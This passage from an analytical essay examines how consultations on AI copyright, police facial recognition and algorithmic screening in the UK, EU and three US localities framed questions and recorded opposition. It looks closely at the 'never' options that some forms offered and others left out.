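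Option 3 was a compromise, but it was a poor second choice for both of the sides it was meant to reconcile. UK Music, which represents the music industry, objected to the principle of an opt-out because consent "must be obtained, never assumed", and for creators who thought an opt-out unworkable there was little difference between options 2 and 3. Asking people which option they prefer can understate support for a compromise that many would rank second, but in this case it probably hid little support for option 3.

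None of this measures what the general public thinks. In a representative survey on the four options, many people would be considering data mining exceptions for the first time, so naming a preferred option could sway them far more easily than it did respondents to this consultation.

### What the government decided in March 2026

On 18 March 2026 the UK government announced that a copyright exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". It cited the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the AI sector and in other countries. It did not name a new preferred option.

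The government also did not adopt the option that 81 percent had chosen. It argued that if UK law applied to models trained abroad, some companies might withdraw them from Britain or release them late, and British start-ups that build on those models would suffer. It decided not to legislate on this for now and to leave the matter to the courts, although in 2024 ministers had refused to wait for litigation because it might never provide certainty. In Getty Images' case against the developer Stability AI, a judge had held that a model trained abroad could in principle be an infringing copy, but only if it contained copies of the works, which Stability's model did not. The case was under appeal at the time of the report.

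Respondents had been nearly unanimous on disclosure, where the government proposed to develop best practice with industry and keep monitoring the rules in the EU and California. It would also gather more evidence on alternatives, including a focused exception for research or other public purposes. Its clearest proposal for changing the law was on a side issue: ending the special copyright protection for works created solely by a computer, which most people who answered that question supported.

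In practice, the result was option 0, which the government had rejected before consulting the public and which one in ten respondents preferred. Creators had stopped the exception but had not obtained the disclosure most of them wanted.

Little had changed by the autumn. *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan's petition to Parliament, called for a legal duty on developers to disclose the copyrighted works they use. It collected 10,463 signatures, about as many as the online form had responses. The government replied on 27 August that it would look at best practice on transparency in a review it had announced in March. On 13 October, Caroline Dinenage, chair of the culture committee, wrote to the minister for creative industries that after a reorganisation of government it was unclear who was responsible for the subject (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She asked when the government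 would publish that review, and when it would open a consultation it had planned for the summer on digital imitations of people's voices and faces.

### The parts played by the consultation, Parliament and the campaign

While the consultation was open, Parliament was debating a bill on the use of data. The House of Lords tried to add copyright provisions, and Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*, a law firm's briefing, describes the long dispute that followed as the two houses sent the bill back and forth. The final compromise, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, required the government to publish a progress statement, an economic assessment and a full report by 18 March 2026. Parliament did not choose among the consultation's options, but it gave the government's original four a legal status, because ministers had to consider them and could decide whether to consider any others.

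The campaign is harder to separate from the consultation, since it supplied many of the responses. It could also apply pressure in other ways. In *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026), an interview published by ALCS, a society that collects royalties for authors, Dinenage mentioned Elton John and Paul McCartney among the government's best-known critics. Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024) recounts that the previous government decided on a broad exception with no opt-out after a consultation in 2021, then dropped it when the creative industries objected. The same industries might well have defeated the opt-out plan even if the form had asked only how to carry it out.

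The timing also suggests that the count of responses did not decide the matter alone. The consultation closed in February 2025, and when the government published the 88 percent figure in December, it was still "continuing to consider all options". It did not drop its preference for the original plan until 13 months after the consultation closed.

The consultation most clearly helped by giving ministers information that a protest would not have supplied. They learned that several AI developers also disliked the plan, so dropping it would lose them less support in the technology sector than they might have assumed. They also received proposals for a focused exception, which was not among the four options and which the government has since committed to examining.

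## Police facial recognition: the EU questionnaire of 2020 and the UK questionnaire of 2025

In 2020 the European Commission, the body that proposes EU laws, asked the public about facial recognition in public places and included "never" among the answers. In December 2025 the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for policing, asked 17 questions about police use of the same technology, and none of the listed answers meant "never". The respondents and the existing law also differed, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the listed answers as a split-ballot experiment could.

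Police use facial recognition in three ways. In live facial recognition, a camera scans people as they pass and software compares their faces with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. In retrospective facial recognition, police take an image from a crime scene and search for the face among photographs of people they have arrested. In officer-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs someone in the street with a phone to check who they are. Many people accept one of these uses and reject another, since a live camera checks everyone who walks by, while a retrospective search starts with one person the police want to identify.

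### The Commission's six answers

The European Commission's questionnaire was open from 19 February to 14 June 2020. It accompanied the Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a policy paper on how to promote the use of AI while addressing its risks. The first part consisted of "how" questions. For instance, people rated how important it was to promote AI in the public sector.

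According to *Europe aims to take global lead with strategies on AI, data*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, leaked drafts of the White Paper contained a two- to three-year ban on facial recognition. The Commission dropped the ban from the paper but kept a pause as one possible answer in its questionnaire.

The full list appears in the German Banking Industry Committee's completed form, *Consultation on the European White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The committee represents about 1,700 banks. The Commission asked whether "remote biometric identification systems" in public spaces needed further EU guidelines or regulation. These systems identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features.

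| Answer (shortened) | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| No further guidelines or regulations are needed | 6.2% |
| Allow these systems only in certain cases or under certain conditions | 15% |
| Impose other special requirements | 4.5% |
| No use until a specific EU guideline or law is in place | 29.2% |
| Never allow these systems in publicly accessible spaces | 28% |
| No opinion, or no answer | about 17% |

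Wahl (2020) reports in *Commission*, a short piece for a European criminal law journal, that the Commission received more than 1,250 contributions. Roughly 350 respondents therefore chose "never".

Since the question was about regulation, the Commission could easily have offered only different levels of regulation as answers. If it had left out "never" and everyone who chose it had picked the next strictest answer instead, 57 percent would have asked for EU rules before any use. The Commission could then have reported a majority for rules without readers knowing that about half of this majority wanted no facial recognition in public at all.

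Adding the two answers together and reporting that 57 percent opposed the technology would be just as misleading. A company that hoped to sell such systems and wanted legal certainty could choose "not until", and so could someone who hoped the law would take years. The Commission also described any use as an exception to a "current general prohibition", which may have made waiting for a law seem like the normal position.

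Individual citizens were far more opposed than organisations. Among citizens, 55.4 percent chose "never", compared with 29.5 percent of civil society organisations. More of those organisations (36.2 percent) wanted EU rules first. Academic respondents also leaned towards rules first, with 39 percent choosing that answer. Among businesses, 30.2 percent had no opinion and 23.7 percent would allow the systems in certain cases.

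Asking only whether people were concerned would have hidden most of this variation. Wahl reports that 90 percent of participants feared that AI would violate fundamental rights, yet fewer than a third of respondents wanted to keep facial recognition out of public spaces permanently. Comments in favour of conditions can also be hard to classify. The German Banking Industry Committee wrote that only systems with an error rate "close to 0%" should be used. This could be a strict safeguard or, if no system can meet it, a rejection of the technology.

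### The campaign for "never"

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, wrote a guide for individuals filling in the form, *Public consultation on the “White Paper on Artificial Intelligence”* (2020). EDRi strongly recommended the "never" answer, arguing that biometric identification would lead to mass surveillance, discourage people from assembling and speaking freely, and do the most harm to groups that the police already watch closely. The guide may help to explain why citizens were so much more opposed than organisations, although the figures do not show how many citizens had read it.

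EDRi's advice on the other questions shows how hard it was to express a refusal that the Commission had not listed as an answer. Opponents of AI in public services could only rate its promotion as "not important at all". This is a weak substitute, because a person can be indifferent to promoting something without wanting to stop it. To explain why they disagreed with limiting new rules to high-risk uses, people had to tick "other" instead of "no", because only "other" opened a 500-character text box.

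The Commission also asked people to rate six concerns about AI. EDRi gave all of them the highest score except inaccuracy, which it rated one point lower because it thought companies could respond to complaints about accuracy by collecting more data and building more effective surveillance. An opponent of the technology who rates inaccuracy as a serious concern may therefore be counted as someone who wants a better system.

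When the Commission asked which "high-risk" use was most concerning, EDRi listed several uses that it wanted banned, including predictive policing and AI that determines access to essential public services, and added that these were "beyond 'risk'". On facial recognition, it could call for a ban by ticking one box, without adding an explanation.

### How "never" became a ban with exceptions

When the Commission prepared the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, it considered completely banning remote biometric identification in public spaces. It rejected a ban because that would rule out limited security uses, such as responding to an imminent terrorist threat. It also rejected the option of adding no special restrictions. The Commission attributed the demand for a complete ban to some civil society organisations, although more than half of the citizens who responded had chosen that answer.

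Article 5 of the Act prohibits police from using live identification in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions:

- searching for missing people or for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

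A court or an independent authority must normally authorise each use in advance. A country must also pass its own law before its police can rely on any of the exceptions.

In *Recital 32*, part of the Act's preamble, EU lawmakers justified the restriction on grounds similar to EDRi's. They wrote that live identification can create a feeling of constant surveillance and deter people from assembling, and that technical errors can lead to discrimination.

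The prohibition is still much narrower than the "never" answer on the form, which covered remote identification by anyone, including shops, and made no distinction between live and retrospective searches. Article 5 applies only to live use by law enforcement, while the Act regulates retrospective searches as high-risk. Respondents who chose "not until" have the EU legislation they were waiting for, but those who chose "never" got only part of what they wanted. The Commission counted the two groups separately, so readers can tell which group wanted more than the law provides.

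The consultation gave supporters of a ban a published figure to cite, but it did not determine the final text of the law. France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark argued that public security could justify facial recognition under strict legal conditions. The European Parliament voted in 2023 for a ban without such exceptions, but national governments restored them in the final negotiations.

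The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. In Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions as ban on high-risk AI systems*, Orssich, one of the Act's co-authors, says that countries may adopt stricter rules but not looser ones. A national parliament can therefore still choose "never". Critics of Hungary's law on police facial recognition argue that it is too loose and breaches Article 5.

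### The Home Office's 17 questions

The British consultation ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, wrote in the foreword to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) that using facial recognition "at significantly greater scale" required a more specific legal framework. She credited live facial recognition with 962 arrests by London's Metropolitan Police in a year, and acknowledged that some people had significant doubts.

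Police already used all three forms of facial recognition. Ten forces in England and Wales had tried live recognition, two had the phone app, and officers ran more than 25,000 retrospective searches a month on the national database.

| Question | Subject | Answers offered | Closest to a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apply the new framework to all biometric technologies | Agree, neither, disagree, don't know | None |
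| 2–4 | Include systems that infer emotions or actions, systems that recognise objects, and future technologies | Yes, no, don't know | None |
| 5 | Apply the framework only to law enforcement | Agree, neither, disagree, don't know | None |
| 6, 7 | Other factors in judging interference with privacy and other rights | Own words | An objection, presented as a factor |
| 8 | Take the seriousness of harm into account | Agree, neither, disagree, don't know | None |
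| 9 | What makes harm serious | Own words | A very high threshold |
| 10 | Require senior authorisation for some uses | Agree, neither, disagree, don't know | None |
| 11 | When police should need independent permission | Own words | "Always" |
| 12 | When police may search other government databases | Yes, no or don't know for three purposes | "No" to all three |
| 13 | Safeguards for those searches | Yes, no or don't know for four safeguards, and own words | Further "limitations" |
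| 14 | Create a single oversight body | Agree, neither, disagree, don't know | None |
| 15 | Powers of that body | Yes, no or don't know for 12 powers, and own words | Power to seek injunctions against risky uses |
| 16 | Let that body set rules against bias | Agree, neither, disagree, don't know | None |
| 17 | What those rules should cover | Own words | A rule against certain uses |

Most of the agree-or-disagree questions, and questions 2 to 4, also had a box for an explanation, so opponents had plenty of space to write. But they could not give an answer that the Home Office would count as opposition.

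"Disagree" was an especially misleading option for people who wanted to protest against police facial recognition. Disagreeing with question 1 meant rejecting a new law for some or all biometric technologies, which would leave police free to use them under the existing rules. Opponents who wanted to restrict facial recognition had to agree with the Home Office that the new law should cover it.

The closest answer to a refusal was "no" to question 12, but this question concerned only searches of databases such as passport photographs, and the answer was ambiguous. Someone who answered "no" to "Searches should be for 'serious' offences" might have meant that police should not search passport photographs even for a murder, or that they should be able to search them for shoplifting too. The Home Office's accompanying *Options assessment* (2025) said officials were consulting on when, "if at all",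 police should be allowed to make these searches, but the question on the form was worded "In what circumstances".

The Home Office also chose to ask about purposes and circumstances rather than about each of the three forms of facial recognition, explaining that the new law would have to apply to every existing and possible use. That is a reasonable way to draft a law, but it made it difficult for respondents to reject one form while accepting another. A shopkeeper might accept retrospective searches for murder suspects but want no live cameras on her high street. If she agreed with the new framework, stricter authorisation and strong oversight, she would tick the same boxes as a neighbour who would welcome a camera van outside every station as long as a senior officer had approved it. Only her comments could distinguish them, and only if the people coding the responses had a category for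 "no live use".

The Home Office printed results from its own survey just before asking whether the seriousness of harm should matter. In that survey, around nine in ten people accepted live or retrospective facial recognition for terrorism, murder and sexual violence. Respondents who read this first may have thought more about which crimes justified the technology than about whether police should have it.

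### Two options, both with facial recognition

The Home Office compared only two options in its assessment. Option 0 was to "do nothing" and keep the existing laws and oversight bodies. Option 1 was to create a new legal framework with a single oversight body. Police would keep facial recognition under both options. Officials did not assess a ban, a ban on live use alone, or a pause until Parliament had passed a law.

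In its defence, the government said that police use was already lawful and only its rules were in question. The Home Office noted that in the Bridges case of 2020, the Court of Appeal had ruled that police had a legal basis for using the technology, made up of common law powers, legislation and published guidance. The difficulty was that this "patchwork" was complex. A resident of Croydon in south London, for example, would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and detailed documents from the local force to understand why police could scan faces on the local high street. At ministerial roundtables that included civil society groups, officials had found a consensus that clearer law would help.

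The Bridges judgment was less favourable to the police than this account suggests. The court also found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Even if all current use were lawful, Parliament could still prohibit it, so a ban or a pause was a real option.

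In an EU country that has passed no law on the exceptions, police may not use live facial recognition in public, whereas in England and Wales they may use it unless Parliament stops them. Opponents in the EU can therefore block police use by persuading a national parliament not to act, but British opponents need a new law.

The Home Office asked only about rules, which arguably kept to the official principle against consulting on settled matters. It was also open about wanting wider use of facial recognition. But it did not tell respondents that it had ruled out a ban or a pause, or why, although English law can require a body running a consultation to mention alternatives it has rejected. In the copyright consultation, by contrast, ministers had kept a rejected option on the form.

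### Replies from opponents and supporters of regulated use

Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, argued in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* that live recognition "effectively inverts" the presumption of innocence by checking people's identity against their will. It also objected that police hold custody images of many people they have never charged. Statewatch agreed with the Home Office that existing rules were inadequate, so in a simple tally it could be counted as a supporter of new legislation. It discussed live recognition under a separate heading, making a distinction that the Home Office had left out of its questions.

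Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, was mainly concerned about the planned expansion. Its *Mass expansion of facial recognition will “perpetuate existing biases”* (2025) carries a report from The Times, published on the day the consultation opened, that police in every city, town and village would adopt live recognition under government plans. In the report, Jake Hurfurt, the group's head of research, pointed to repeated findings of institutional racial bias in policing. A respondent who accepted those findings could have supported every safeguard in question 15 and still thought that none of them would make the expansion acceptable.

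The civil liberties organisation Liberty had worked with King's College London to survey more than 2,000 adults in June 2025 for the university's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*. They asked separately how comfortable people were with different uses, from retrospective analysis of CCTV footage to live surveillance.

Supporters of regulated use had less trouble with the form. Gikay (2026), an academic at Brunel University in London, argued for an oversight body and for higher levels of authorisation for more intrusive uses. He could support both by ticking "agree" in questions 10 and 14. He presented this approach as an alternative to two proposals he described as common, a moratorium and a blanket prohibition in public spaces. He cited a 2022 legal review led by Matthew Ryder, a senior barrister, as an example of a call for prohibition. The Home Office had welcomed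 that review in its consultation paper, so officials must already have known about the idea of stopping use in public spaces.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also recommended a comprehensive law in May 2025, according to POST, the research office that briefs the British Parliament on science and technology. The law would clarify the limits, lawfulness and proportionality of biometric systems. It could allow wide use with good safeguards or very little use, depending on where Parliament set the limits.

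Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported that in June 2026, after the consultation closed, digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter listing the "minimum, necessary" human rights protections they wanted in the new law. A group that would prefer a ban could reasonably send such a list once it expects the government to legislate for wider use. The list therefore shows what the group would demand if use went ahead, but is poor evidence that the group wants it to.

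### The survey behind "two in three"

The Home Office's claim that two in three people support police use of facial recognition comes from a survey it commissioned in January 2025. Its report, *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), describes a random sample from an existing panel of people recruited by address. Researchers invited 9,676 residents of England and Wales aged 16 and over, and 3,920 of them, about 40 percent, gave usable responses. They weighted the results by age, gender and region. Random error in the main result is about two percentage points.

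Overall, 64 percent supported police use of facial recognition, 11 percent opposed it, and the rest had no preference or did not know. Most of the support was mild, with 49 percent tending to support it and 14 percent strongly in favour. A third had heard nothing or hardly anything about police use before the survey, so their opinions may have been as changeable as those that Zaller and Feldman describe.

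Home Office researchers and a contractor wrote the questions after consulting police bodies and an official ethics group. The published script, the Home Office's *Public Attitudes to Police Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, shows that people read a one-sentence description of each type of facial recognition before they stated their support. One described technology that compares live video with police images "to quickly locate wanted criminals". The descriptions gave a purpose but not error rates or the number of people a camera might scan. People then chose from lists of eight benefits and 12 concerns, with boxes for adding others.

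These lists are evidence against the suspicion that the Home Office simply prompted people to approve. The questionnaire listed more concerns than benefits and put the concerns last. They included false identification, bias and the normalisation of surveillance, so respondents had just seen most of the main arguments against the technology when they reached the question about support.

Later in the survey, people judged four scenarios, and this time they could refuse.

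| Scenario | Always acceptable | Usually | Sometimes | Never | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective search for a suspect | 36% | 45% | 16% | 1% | 2% |
| Live recognition to find suspects | 24% | 35% | 29% | 8% | 4% |
| Live recognition to find vulnerable people | 31% | 35% | 26% | 5% | 4% |
| Officer-initiated check in the street | 17% | 33% | 34% | 11% | 5% |

The Home Office added up the first three columns and reported that 88 percent found live facial recognition for suspects acceptable. This total combines the 59 percent who found it always or usually acceptable with the 29 percent who answered "sometimes". A person who would accept live cameras only during a terrorist attack could answer "sometimes".

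Even so, the table is the best evidence in the government's favour. People could reject each use outright, and few did. For live recognition, 8 percent chose "never", compared with 28 percent in the EU consultation, where respondents selected themselves. More than 8 percent would almost certainly have ticked a "never" box on the British form too.

The Home Office already had these results when it opened the consultation, and it printed them in the document. About one person in 12 considered live recognition for suspects never acceptable, and one in nine said the same of the phone check. People also distinguished between the uses. The form the Home Office then gave the wider public had no "never" option and did not allow separate answers for each type.

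Averages also don't show who objects. People who were Black, aged 16 to 34, or lesbian, gay or bisexual were significantly more likely to oppose police use. Support was 81 percent among people who trusted the police completely and 30 percent among those who did not trust them at all, though only 39 percent of the second group were opposed. According to the Times report on Big Brother Watch's site, minority groups were more likely to avoid places with live cameras.

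The minister wanted police to use facial recognition more, but none of the published questions asked whether they should. An Ipsos poll with the Daily Mail came closer. In *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*, 64 percent supported and 17 percent opposed government plans to fund 40 new vans with live recognition "to identify wanted criminals". The wording describes the benefit and no drawback, but the result suggests that support extends to wider use. A smaller survey reported by Policing Insight in 2026 found that almost 80 percent of 1,001 people were comfortable with police searching for people on watchlists, but about 55 percent trusted the police with the technology.

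### The government's decision in November 2026

The Home Office had promised to respond within 12 weeks, but it published its response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), on 4 November 2026, almost nine months after the consultation closed. On the same day, it announced "tough new safeguards" and an independent watchdog to oversee police use of current and future technologies in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). It had already proposed such a body in the consultation paper, so the announcement is weak evidence that the replies changed its mind.

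The government plans to put the rules into a Police Reform Bill. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the bill would cover law enforcement and some safeguarding uses in England and Wales, and businesses would get a separate code. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of such technology, responded on 17 November in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). The commissioner supported the framework but wanted lawmakers to define the safeguards. Under the Home Office's original proposal, the new watchdog would probably absorb the commissioner's role.

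Civil liberties groups still objected to the technology itself. In TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*, they called live facial recognition "intrusive" and "indiscriminate", and the government replied that police had to use it proportionately. When the bill reaches Parliament, members will be able to propose the ban or pause that the Home Office left off its questionnaire.

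## Residents who rejected the system itself: Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland

When a form has no option to refuse, people can still do so at a council hearing or a community meeting. Officials then decide what goes into the record. Pandey and Saxena (2026) studied such records from three American localities in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores families for the risk of child abuse and neglect. Detroit's police use facial recognition. In Oakland, California, the city council must approve surveillance technology before a department can acquire it.

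They claim that public bodies keep the input that fits their paperwork, such as attendance counts, coded comments and compliance reports, and drop the input that would constrain them most, especially demands not to deploy a system. They call this the "legibility trap", after the political scientist James Scott's account of how states simplify social life into standard forms that officials can administer. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because an agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it sets the categories in contracts and report templates before the first meeting. Running the meeting better would therefore not help.

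### How the study read 22 documents

Eight of the documents concern Allegheny County, seven concern Detroit and seven concern Oakland. They include contracts, evaluations, ordinances, minutes and annual reports. Pandey and Saxena used critical discourse analysis, a method that treats wording and even grammar as evidence of who holds power. They coded each document in five categories. They illustrated the categories with a passage in which Allegheny County calls community engagement a "priority" and says it sought input through various meetings, six of them specific to the project.

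| Category | What the researchers looked for | What they found in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Voice representation | Whether residents are quoted, paraphrased, counted or missing | No family named or quoted |
| Input language | Words for what residents contributed, from "feedback" to "refusal" | "Priority" and a number of meetings |
| Decision language | The reasons given for the decision | None here; accuracy elsewhere in the document |
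| Structural position | Whether residents' views are a condition of acting, or sit in an appendix | A prominent place, but only for procedure |
| Absence markers | Claims that residents made elsewhere and the document omits | No trace of what people said at the meetings |

The study depends most on the last category, because its main claim is about omissions. Pandey and Saxena say they marked an absence only if another document in the collection contained the missing claim, and they say they included one document by a community group for each case. But all eight documents they list for Allegheny come from the county or from people it hired. Their evidence of what families there would have said comes from academic research outside the collection.

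Both researchers coded every document and settled their disagreements by discussion. They did not publish how often they had agreed beforehand, arguing that interpretive work should be judged by its coherence and close description. Most disagreements were about the distinction between input language and absence, which matters most for their claim. They recommend that later studies use more coders and report agreement. The documents are public, so readers can check the coding themselves.

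### Allegheny County's score for families

When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a call screener in Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS) decides with a supervisor whether to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which calculates a score from 1 to 20 from county records. The current version estimates how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the default is to investigate, though supervisors can override it.

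Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS) asked for bids to build predictive tools in 2014, before it held the meetings it counts as community engagement. Its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes three early meetings with "key external stakeholders and funders", then three open ones. The department invited more than 30 groups to the open meetings, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union, to discuss the work so far, the timeline for implementation and the results. The document lists these meetings in answer to the question of whether the community was involved in the decision to use the tool, but it does not say that anyone at them was asked whether the county should score families at all.

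Pandey and Saxena argue that the "community" in these documents consisted of professionals, such as service providers, foundations and a family court judge, and that affected families never appear as participants. The county's own collection of papers, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), makes this less certain. It includes an evaluation by the consultants Hornby Zeller Associates, who list the judge and the foundations among the people they interviewed. They also list "consumer groups" among those at the community meetings, and in American social services "consumers" usually means the people who use the services. Some families may therefore have had a representative at the meetings, although nothing shows that a parent under investigation spoke.

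The study also describes the meetings too narrowly. It quotes a passage about data privacy, in which presenters explained that the tool used only data the county already held, and concludes that engagement was about data ownership. In the next paragraph, Hornby Zeller report that people also raised the possibility that the tool might maintain or worsen racial or socioeconomic disparities. Presenters replied that the tool should ideally make decisions more consistent and leave less room for screeners' own biases.

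The record thus included poverty as a possible source of unequal results, but not the more basic objection that a family's poverty should not count as a sign of danger to its children. Pandey and Saxena found this objection in research with affected families published in 2019, but in none of the county's documents. Two of the tool's designers co-wrote that research, so they knew of the objection, though the research was published three years after the tool's launch.

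Eubanks (2018), who wrote a critical book on automated decisions about the poor, made a related argument in public. The county has data on parents who use public services but not on those who pay for private help, so poorer families get higher scores and more scrutiny. Erin Dalton, who ran the department's data office, had told her, "We definitely oversample the poor", but thought the data could still help to protect children. The department said that for 45 percent of families, receiving public benefits lowered the score compared with similar families who did not receive them. Eubanks inferred that it raised the score for the other 55 percent. Neither figure shows whether benefits should affect the score.

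In November 2018 Allegheny County DHS removed public benefits data from the tool because, it said, its current data no longer matched the older data used to build the model. It kept jail, juvenile probation and child welfare records. Call screeners had more visible influence than critics did. They asked for the current allegation to be part of the score, and the department, which had first decided against this, wrote that it had "yielded".

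Pandey and Saxena criticise the ethics review for turning a political question into one about accuracy. In the review, Dare and Gambrill wrote that it was hard to think of an ethical argument against using the most accurate instrument. Yet a parent could accept that the score was accurate and still object to the county calculating it from her medical history. The reviewers also considered consent, stigma and racial disparities, and they compared the tool with having no tool. They pointed out that screeners would still make these decisions either way, with their own errors and biases. Staff had been investigating almost half of the cases the model scored as lowest-risk and dismissing one in four of those it scored as highest-risk. Families would still have faced investigation without the tool, and the county was right to weigh that.

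A later county document is harder to reconcile with the legibility trap, because it includes objections that come close to a demand not to deploy the tool. Allegheny County DHS (2024) summarised research on the tool, including discussion groups that outside researchers had held with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and non-profit managers. Most of their comments were negative. Participants feared wider surveillance and said the money would be better spent if given to families. Developing and evaluating the first version had cost about $1.2 million, though foundations paid for the evaluations.

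The county then dismissed the participants' concerns as apparently unjustified. It cited evidence that, among the highest-risk referrals, the tool had cut the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Pandey and Saxena cite a different study, in which the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent disparity and screeners' judgement reduced it to 9 percent. Both results concern race, and neither addresses the objection, which the county had recorded, from people who would rather have had the money. Allegheny County DHS's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as still in use and lists community engagement among the steps that led to it.

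### Detroit's contract vote and its 2021 ordinance

According to Pandey and Saxena, Detroit's police signed a contract with DataWorks Plus for facial recognition software in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. WXYZ's *Detroit City Council votes to renew DPD's facial recognition contract*, a local television report, describes a three-year, $1 million contract "first approved in July 2017", but doesn't specify whether the council or only city officials approved it.

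The contract ended in July 2020, but police kept using the software, BridgeDetroit reported. The council postponed a vote on an extension to allow more discussion with residents, then approved it on 29 September. By then the software had contributed to the wrongful arrests of at least two Black men, and about 30 people spoke against it at the hearing, according to *Detroit facial recognition here to stay; City Council votes to extend contract* (Ikonomova, 2020). By the police's own count, reported in Vice's *Detroit Extends Contract of Facial Recognition Program That Doesn’t Work*, officers had used it 106 times, obtained 64 matches and made 12 arrests with its help.

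Tawana Petty, an organiser who spoke, said that Detroit was using a racially biased technology on its Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. James Tate, a council member who voted for the contract, said that many victims of crime did not feel safe and wanted "any and all tools" that might bring justice. The council voted six to three to extend the contract for two years at about $220,000.

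Pandey and Saxena conclude that the council reduced a charge of structural racism to one preference among others, which could then be outweighed. Their source for the debate is a news story, WDET's *Detroit City Council Approves Facial Recognition Contract Extension Despite Opposition*, which they classify as a public record. A reporter chose which remarks to quote, and members may have answered Petty at more length than the story reports. Although the story is good evidence of what she and Tate said, it is poor evidence of how her testimony was treated in the official record.

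Detroit's opponents, unlike respondents to the British police questionnaire, faced a decision that could have gone their way. The contract would have failed if two of the six members in the majority had switched sides. An elected council can understand an objection and still reasonably outvote it. The 30 speakers had selected themselves from a city of more than 600,000 people, and Tate was thinking of residents who had not come, though he had no measure of how many of them agreed with him. By the study's reasoning, a council falls into the trap whether it leaves an objection out of the record or records it and then outvotes it, so it could escape only by giving in. It would be fairer to ask whether members answered the reasons they heard. In WDET's account, Tate talked about safety and did not address racial bias, so Petty had grounds for complaint even if the vote was legitimate.

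If the council had rejected the contract, officers might still have carried on with an ageing system, so opponents needed a ban to be certain of stopping it. The contract paid for maintenance such as software patches and updates, as Fox 2 Detroit's *Detroit council approves contract to continue use of facial recognition software* explained, and police had already managed without one for more than two months.

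In 2021, after years of campaigning, the council passed an ordinance on Community Input Over Government Surveillance. It requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology. But in "exigent circumstances", police can continue or expand their use of the technology without prior approval. Petty objected that police would define the emergency themselves, that the council would approve it in closed session, and that repeated extensions could cancel the rule.

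Some emergency exception is reasonable, since a council can't hold a hearing during a kidnapping. How much it weakens the rule depends on who decides what counts as an emergency and how soon the permission expires. Pandey and Saxena treat the clause as proof that officials turned a binding refusal into one that police can bypass, but they don't report any case of police using it.

### Oakland's vote before purchase

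Oakland's rules came out of a campaign against the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance project at the city's port. In January 2016 the city created a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers. A later ordinance, amended in 2021, gives the commission a fixed place in every purchase. As Pandey and Saxena describe it, the procedure has five steps:

1. A city department that wants surveillance technology takes its proposal to the commission.
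2. The commission reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation.
3. The council considers the recommendation. It must then determine that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs, and that civil liberties and civil rights are safeguarded.
4. The council votes, and the department can go ahead only if the vote is yes.
5. The council receives annual reports on the technology's use.

Refusal is possible because the department does not get the technology if the council votes no or never votes. In Oakland, the police therefore have to win a vote to get the technology, whereas in England and Wales the opponents of live facial recognition have to win one to stop it. But Oakland residents cannot vote on the technology themselves, and the commission, which has no veto, would still be an adviser on Arnstein's ladder.

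Pandey and Saxena consider this a partial escape from the trap and credit four conditions: the power to refuse was in the law before any particular proposal came up, the reviewing body is independent of the police, the department has to make the case for the technology, and it must keep reporting afterwards. But Detroit has also required a council vote since 2021, and Oakland's ordinance has an emergency clause, according to the study. The cities therefore differ less than the labels suggest, and the main difference is Oakland's independent commission.

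The study does not name any purchase that Oakland's commission or council refused or changed. The nearest thing to a refusal is the city's ban on its own government's use of facial recognition, which MuckRock had listed by August 2019. The council was evidently willing to reject a whole technology, but a general ban doesn't show that the purchase procedure has ever stopped a particular system. Even a complete list of votes could mislead, because departments may withhold proposals they expect to be refused. The procedure would then restrain them without producing any refusals, as Bachrach and Baratz suspected of the citizens' commission in New Haven.

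The procedure also depends on departments obeying it. In 2021 the group Secure Justice sued, alleging that the police and the city attorney's office had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested. The nine volunteer commissioners had no full-time staff to pursue the requests. Pandey and Saxena conclude that the trap had moved from whether officials acknowledge opposition to whether they comply with the law. They give neither the city's defence nor the result of the case, yet their summary table presents the police's refusal to hand over documents as a fact. If the allegation was true, the procedure had a serious weakness, because commissioners cannot weigh a system's costs without information from the department that wants it.

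Other places have copied the model. By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had passed some version of it.

### Participation that takes AI as given

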